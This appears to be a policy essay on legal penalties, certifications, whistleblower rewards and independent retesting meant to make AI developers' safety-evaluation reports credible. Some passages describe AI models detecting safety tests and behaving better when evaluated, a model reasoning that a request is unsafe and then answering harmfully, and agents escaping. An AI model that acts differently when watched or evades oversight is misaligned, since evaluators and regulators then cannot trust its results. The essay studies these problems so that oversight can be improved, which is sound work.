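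The second difficulty is prosecuting omissions. A concealment charge requires a legal duty to disclose, and a voluntary arrangement usually creates none. A developer that hands over the results of six tests out of ten may have committed no offence, unless it also claimed that these were all the tests it ran. A report published only on the company's website is even harder to prosecute this way, because the developer made no statement to the government, even if officials read the report.

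Investors have stronger protection against half-truths. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, prohibits omitting material facts when the omission makes a statement misleading, and it applies to both private and listed companies. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that complete silence does not violate that part of the rule, but confirmed that a half-truth can. A developer that raised money by citing only its six reassuring tests would face a serious risk of liability if the other four would have mattered to a reasonable investor and it acted intentionally or, in most courts, recklessly. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

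The closest precedent is Theranos, a private company that made false claims about what its blood tests could do. A jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of wire fraud against investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, and she was sentenced to more than eleven years in prison. As with the Florida clinics that invented trial data, it was easier to convict her for taking money under false pretences than for endangering the people who relied on the tests. Investors in an AI company may not care much about a biological-weapons test unless a bad result would have delayed the product or exposed the company to lawsuits.

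AI developers would face more liability if they listed on a stock market. If a company repeats a false evaluation result in the registration document for its public offering, investors can sue the company without proving fault. They can also sue the directors and the executives who signed the document, who are liable unless they show that they made a reasonable investigation. This standard is close to the negligence rule discussed earlier for drug company managers, and it would apply to AI developers without any new AI law.

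The False Claims Act requires a claim for government money, so it doesn't cover a report that a developer gives to a government institute without payment. It could apply if the developer sold the model to a federal agency and gave it false test results that the agency relied on in paying. Reckless disregard of the truth is enough for liability. The Supreme Court has set a demanding standard for materiality under the Act, and the case would be weaker if the agency kept paying after it learned the truth. Unlike SB 53, the Act offers whistleblowers a reward, which would give an evaluator who knew of a false result a financial reason to report it.

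The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove intent to act against material claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy. The resulting order required Workado to stop making unsupported claims and to notify customers, but imposed no fine. The lack of a fine is typical of a first case, because the FTC generally needs an existing order or rule before it can collect civil penalties for deception. A frontier developer's safety report is also less obviously a sales claim than an accuracy figure in an advertisement, though business customers read such reports before they buy.

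A report given only to a foreign institute would normally fall outside section 1001. For a report to Britain's AI Security Institute, the relevant law would be the Fraud Act 2006, which punishes a dishonest false representation with up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person intended to make a gain or cause a loss. A manager who hid a bad result so that a product could launch on time would probably meet that requirement, but one who did it to avoid embarrassment might not.

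## Which penalties would make AI developers' reports credible

Penalties are more likely to make AI developers' reports credible if they apply to exact statements, such as the number of test runs, and if someone outside the company regularly repeats the tests. A regulator who doubts a carmaker's emissions figure can run the official test on one of the cars, but AI models have no official test. Prosecutors may therefore struggle to show that an evaluation report is false, and even more to show that someone lied. Raising the fine does little to make either easier to prove.

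### Why an AI result is hard to prove false

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, points out that there is no agreed way to evaluate even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The framework would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop methods later, with the companies whose models it would evaluate. Until then, a developer accused of misreporting can usually claim that its method was reasonable, as the Wilmington Trust executives did about their loan reporting.

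A model can also score low because its testers put too little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. This includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools and letting it try again. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt, it scores 5% when the tester allows one attempt, but 64% when the tester allows twenty and counts any success. A developer that wants a lower score can therefore allow fewer attempts and still report the result truthfully.

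Developers can also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that the law should require test results from before and after a developer adds safeguards. Results from only the second test may show that the model refused to help with a weapon, but not how much it could help someone who got around the refusal. California's vetoed SB 1047 did not explicitly require both sets of results.

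Software tests are often easy to repeat, so a developer may have dozens of runs to choose from when it reports results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

Even an honest report can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a safety test, a problem that *Evaluation Faking* (2025) examines. An AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests. Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal how it will behave. For example, the same study found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, often identified a request as unsafe in its reasoning and then gave a harmful answer anyway.

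Developers also keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Investigators could still measure a Volkswagen's emissions years after its sale, but a prosecutor who tests an AI model a year after its release may be testing a different version, unless the developer kept the original.

### Two disputes over reported scores

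In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The following April, Epoch tested the released version, which solved about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better internal tools or a different subset of the problems. The released model also differed from the one in the announcement. OpenAI's original chart had included a lower score close to Epoch's, but the company had emphasised the higher one. OpenAI seems to have chosen favourable conditions, but nothing public shows that it miscalculated or invented the score.

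Also in April 2025, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. This was also selection, but of a model instead of test conditions, because Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked far lower. Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

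According to a separate rumour, Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions from some tests. Knowingly doing that and presenting the scores as genuine would have been much closer to falsification, but Meta denied it and nobody has proved it. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different tests to get better results. An insider's statement like this is better evidence of intent than any score, although LeCun did not run the Llama 4 team.

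Both companies wanted a high score, but a developer reporting on dangerous capabilities usually wants a low one. A low score is easier to produce because the developer only has to make a weak attempt to elicit those capabilities.

### A report that leaves out the strongest runs

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards before releasing any model that completes at least 50% of 100 simulated cyberattacks. In its tests, the model averages 38% across eight runs with a basic prompt and 61% across four runs with better tools. The developer reports that the model "scored 38%, below the 50% threshold".

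The model averages 45.7% across all twelve runs, which is below the threshold even with the strong runs included. It is above the threshold only if it is judged by its best performance. That is surely the sensible rule for a danger test, because an attacker will use the better tools. But if the developer never wrote the rule down, its lawyers can argue that the report was true.

The reason for the omission also matters, even though it doesn't change the published sentence. If a script failed to load four files and nobody noticed, the report contains an error. If staff excluded the four runs because they believed the tools had leaked the answers, they acted in good faith. If a manager dropped the runs because they would have delayed the release, he knowingly misled the reader.

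Three documents would let a prosecutor tell these cases apart.

A protocol filed before testing specifies the model version, the tasks, the tools and the minimum number of attempts. It also states that the highest score from any completed run counts, and lists the permitted reasons for discarding a run.

To keep a log of every run, the testing software would create an entry when a run starts, so that even an abandoned run leaves a trace, and send a copy outside the company the same day. Deleting records, as Volkswagen's employees did, would then be pointless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues more generally that better documentation of risk management can increase safety and reduce costs. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would make very large developers keep outside verifiers' reports and supporting materials for five years, but it doesn't expressly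 require them to keep records of every run of their own tests. Staff could still run a test outside the logging system. To catch this, Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for the computing power a company uses, so that unexplained use stands out.

In a sworn statement about facts, an officer might write, "We completed twelve runs of this test on this version of the model. The attached table lists all of them, including any we discarded. The highest score was 61%." To hide the four runs that scored above 38%, the officer would have to write "eight" and "38%", which are plainly false.

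An amendment published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee offers a useful model for the offence. The amendment would criminalise knowingly and wilfully submitting a fraudulent certification to the federal truck-safety agency. Its definition covers material omissions, and statements that the person knows to be "false, fictitious, misleading, or incomplete". Including misleading and incomplete statements would close most of the gap that *Thompson* left.

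With these documents, the prosecutor can prove the statement false by comparing it with the log. The omission is material because a score of 61% would have triggered the safeguards. To prove knowledge, the prosecutor could use access records showing that the officer opened the four results, or a message telling staff to leave them out. An officer who never looked at the log might escape a criminal charge, so the statement should also include the words "I have read the log", which an officer who hadn't read it would know to be false.

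Staff who distrust the four runs can still give their reasons next to the scores. The court then doesn't have to decide who was right about the method, because the offence is hiding the runs. The protocol has to require a minimum effort, because the documents can't help if nobody ran the test with better tools.

### Fines scaled to revenue

The European Union already scales its maximum fine to revenue. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $150 million. At a 10% chance of punishment, that fine would deter lies worth up to $15 million to the company, compared with $100,000 under California's law.

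This is a large improvement, but it may still be too little when a leading model's release date is at stake. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a developer gains. A young company with few sales might raise billions from investors because of a model it falsely reported as safe. A law could set the maximum penalty at a share of revenue or a multiple of the gain, whichever is higher.

A fine of this size could be excessive if the dispute is about test methods. A legislature could reserve the highest fines for knowingly false statements about facts in the log, and set much lower ones for carelessness. Shareholders would still pay for the fines, but they also stand to profit from an early release.

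The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, proposes strict liability for the harm that frontier models cause. It argues that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. Strict liability would remove the need to prove it and give developers a reason to find dangers before release. It is less useful against false reports, because the developer pays only after somebody suffers harm. The developer also might not be able to pay for a catastrophe costing many billions of dollars, which is another example of Coffee's deterrence trap.

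### A named officer's certification

The perjury clause that the California Legislature dropped from SB 1047 covered an annual compliance certificate signed by the chief technology officer. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would forbid material falsehoods and omissions in certificates that developers submit to the state, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly.

Requiring an officer to sign a statement that they have read the test log would mainly help prosecutors prove what the officer knew. This has been much of the difficulty in prosecuting Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive. It is less certain that signing would also make officers more honest, because studies of signatures on company accounts couldn't isolate their effect.

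Critics of certification expect officers to collect signatures from junior staff and then sign whatever they are given. They also worry that honest officers would refuse to vouch for an unpredictable technology. Both problems are worse when the certificate is broad. The SB 1047 draft, for example, covered compliance with a set of duties, many of which involved judgement. A narrow certificate would state facts such as the number of runs and the highest score, which an officer can check in an afternoon. If it contained no forecasts, the officer couldn't go to prison for one that turned out wrong.

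Whoever decides whether to release the model should sign the report. The head of testing should sign a separate statement about the log, so that any disagreement between them is visible before the model is released.

### Industry bans and limits on indemnification

Some commentators want prison for executives. Two Common Dreams opinion articles, *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk* and *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, argue that AI executives would install stronger safeguards if they faced prosecution for what their systems do. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. These proposals concern dangerous models, not false reports about them. If they were extended to reports, prosecutors would have to prove what executives knew, a difficulty that has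 slowed the Volkswagen cases.

Banning individuals from the industry may be more practical, and a company would find it hard to compensate them for the ban. Current proposals would exclude dishonest verifiers and auditors but not dishonest developers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department revoke a verifier's licence, and Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A manager at a developer who gave a verifier a falsified report could stay in the job or move to a competitor.

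The FDA's permanent bar on any work for a drug company would probably be too harsh to copy for AI developers. Few people know how to test frontier models, and some of them might move to countries without such a rule. A narrower, five-year ban could stop a person from signing safety reports, supervising tests or serving as a senior officer. It should require a finding that the person knowingly falsified results, with a right of appeal, because many disputes about AI tests involve honest disagreement.

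If the law also fines managers, it needs to stop companies from paying those fines for them. The proposal by Admati and colleagues to limit indemnification and insurance would work well for AI companies, since even the largest personal fine is trivial next to their budgets. Some executives might demand higher pay for the risk, but the fines would still deter misreporting.

### Refusing a developer's own tests

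If a developer knowingly files a false report, an AI regulator could ignore the developer's in-house results for two years and accept only tests by an outside evaluator the regulator chooses. This penalty would borrow from the FDA's Application Integrity Policy.

No current American bill includes quite this penalty, but several would create the means for it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment of a very large developer to reproduce earlier findings. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the department send government auditors to test products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A framework that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October 2026 calls for independent audits before release and access for testers, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework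 for Frontier AI*.

The penalty would hurt developers because outside testing delays a release, and a similar threat to its next cars seems to have influenced Volkswagen. But American developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model, so a regulator couldn't delay a release by rejecting their tests. The penalty requires a law that bars developers from selling a model until the regulator accepts their report. Cantwell's framework comes closer to such a law than Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government would have to persuade a federal judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

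Companies object to letting outside evaluators in. NetChoice, a trade group, said that the auditing rules in an earlier draft of the federal legislation could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But evaluators can work on the developer's premises without copying anything, a requirement the FRONTIER Act would allow for auditors, and financial auditors already see many company secrets. The shortage of qualified evaluators is a more serious problem. If the wait for testing were a year long, refusal could ruin a small developer, so the regulator would need a deadline for finishing the tests.

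### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Brundage and colleagues propose bounties for people who reveal material omissions or deceptions during an audit.

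An employee who knows about the four missing runs can tell investigators where to look, as Dinesh Thakur did at Ranbaxy. An outside test can't do that. If there is a complete log, the employee only needs to say that the report leaves out runs nine to twelve, and doesn't have to take any documents.

A whistleblower's reward depends on the size of the penalty. A whistleblower who received 30% of a $1 million penalty would get $300,000, but a senior researcher at a leading developer might lose more than that in shares and future pay by reporting. At the same rate, a $150 million penalty would bring $45 million. Whistleblower protection should also cover the contractors whom California's legislators left out of SB 53.

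Large rewards for whistleblowers may attract weak or malicious accusations, and employees may delay reporting so that the violation grows. Regulators can limit both problems by paying only when a case succeeds and by reducing the reward for employees who delay. A confidential channel to the government would protect trade secrets better than a leak to a newspaper.

### Vague reports, fewer tests and junior scapegoats

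Developers facing severe penalties might write reports with almost no information in them. A statement like "We found no evidence of unacceptable risk" is hard to prove false because it is so vague. The remedy is a form with compulsory fields for the number of runs, the tools, the scores and the discarded results. The FRONTIER Act would require some of the information developers publish to be machine-readable, which would make blank or evasive answers easier to spot. Developers should be free to explain their uncertainty, but they should still have to give the figures.

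It is harder to stop developers from testing less. Senator Josh Hawley said in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill allowing prosecutors to charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A cautious lawyer might then advise a company not to test whether its agents are capable of crimes. Liability for false reports also discourages testing if a developer can avoid it by not running the test. Requiring minimum tests would help, as would waiving penalties for bad results that developers report and act on.

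Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models and publish the findings, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. That requirement would address the problem only if it specified which tests developers must run and how much effort they must put into them. Otherwise a developer could comply with one weak attempt at testing.

Companies may also blame a junior engineer. The person who deleted four rows from a table is easy to identify, but the manager who said the release "can't slip again" may have left no instruction to falsify anything. The log should record who approved each exclusion, and that person should rank above the engineer who ran the test. Prosecutors could also treat junior staff leniently if they explain who gave the order. Neither measure would hold a manager liable for creating pressure and avoiding questions unless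 the law also punishes a negligent failure to check.

### Safe harbours for prompt correction

Some false reports begin as honest errors that the developer discovers after release. If correcting the report brings the full penalty, the developer has a reason to keep quiet, as Volkswagen had in 2014, and keeping quiet turns the error into a knowing deception.

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for researchers and auditors who test models in good faith. These would not give blanket immunity, and the person seeking protection would have to show that they met the conditions. A safe harbour for corrections could work the same way. The developer would have to correct the report within, say, 14 days of learning about the error and publish all the runs, both before a regulator, journalist or outside tester raised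 the matter.

That last condition is important because a company that confesses when exposure is certain gives the public very little. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

How well the safe harbour works depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a correction would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales, and exposure by someone else would cost the same $50 million plus a $150 million fine. If the chance of exposure is 20%, silence costs $40 million on average, so the developer does better by staying silent even if the law waives the entire fine for a correction. At a 50% chance, silence costs $100 million on average, so the developer does better by correcting the report if it would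 have to pay less than a third of the fine.

The safe harbour must not protect deliberate lies. Otherwise a developer could publish a false report, win customers with the new model and then avoid the penalty by correcting the report a month later. A developer that lied might still deserve a lower fine for confessing, but it should give up what it earned in the meantime, and the people who lied should remain liable.

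Some proposals offer much broader protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would shield developers that opted in to certification by a private body from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, which did not fully advance in 2025, would also have set up voluntary testing panels, and its supporters planned a new version with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). These schemes reward a developer for submitting to checks rather than for correcting a particular mistake. They could bring in companies that would otherwise resist, but Brundage and colleagues warn against trading a broad shield for a shallow audit. A developer with such a shield would also lose less if its report turned out to be false.

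### Why every measure needs independent retesting

A regulator can't impose any of the five penalties until it suspects that a report is false. Fines and bans depend on detecting the false report. An officer can safely sign a false certificate if nobody will compare it with another result, and a regulator has no grounds to refuse a developer's tests until it has caught a false report. Whistleblowers can start a case without an outside test, but only if an insider knows about the problem and decides to speak, so they can't reveal an error that everyone in the company has missed.

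Random retesting, as in the Gujarat trial, would provide a steady chance of detection. Suppose an independent team repeats a random 20% of a developer's tests and detects every false result among them, and the authorities always punish the developer when it does. A developer that falsifies one test then has a 20% chance of punishment, so deterring a lie worth $100 million takes a penalty of more than $500 million. If the developer has to falsify three tests to make the model look safe, the chance rises to 49%, and a penalty of about $205 million is enough. Repeating half the tests would lower the two penalties to $200 million and $114 million.

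The retesting team must have the same version of the model that the developer tested, including the version without safeguards, and must be free to try harder than the developer did. It should also allow for chance. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on 100 independent tasks will typically vary by about five percentage points from run to run. A retest score of 54% is therefore only weak evidence that a reported score of 46% was wrong. A retest score of 61% against a reported 38% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the developer lied, because the developer may have used weaker tools in good faith. Regulators can use retests to decide which reports to investigate, then use the log and the sworn statement to determine whether anyone lied.

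A developer that chooses or pays its own retester can influence the result. The FRONTIER Act would let very large developers hire their own verifier from a list of licensed organisations, and Anthropic's draft would let them pay the evaluator as long as payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, wants a competitive market in which the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. But the auditors in Gujarat also competed for customers and could lose their certificates, which did not keep them honest. The threat of losing a licence is weak if nobody checks the verifier's work until a catastrophe happens. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would remove the developer's influence, and the department could check the verifiers' work by using its power to order new assessments.

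Even good retesting can miss deception. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues think neither of the top two is feasible yet. A developer might hide a stronger model from auditors, or a model might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. More testing, better tools and unannounced checks during ordinary use would reduce the second risk, but a penalty for false statements would not, because the developer may believe its report is true.
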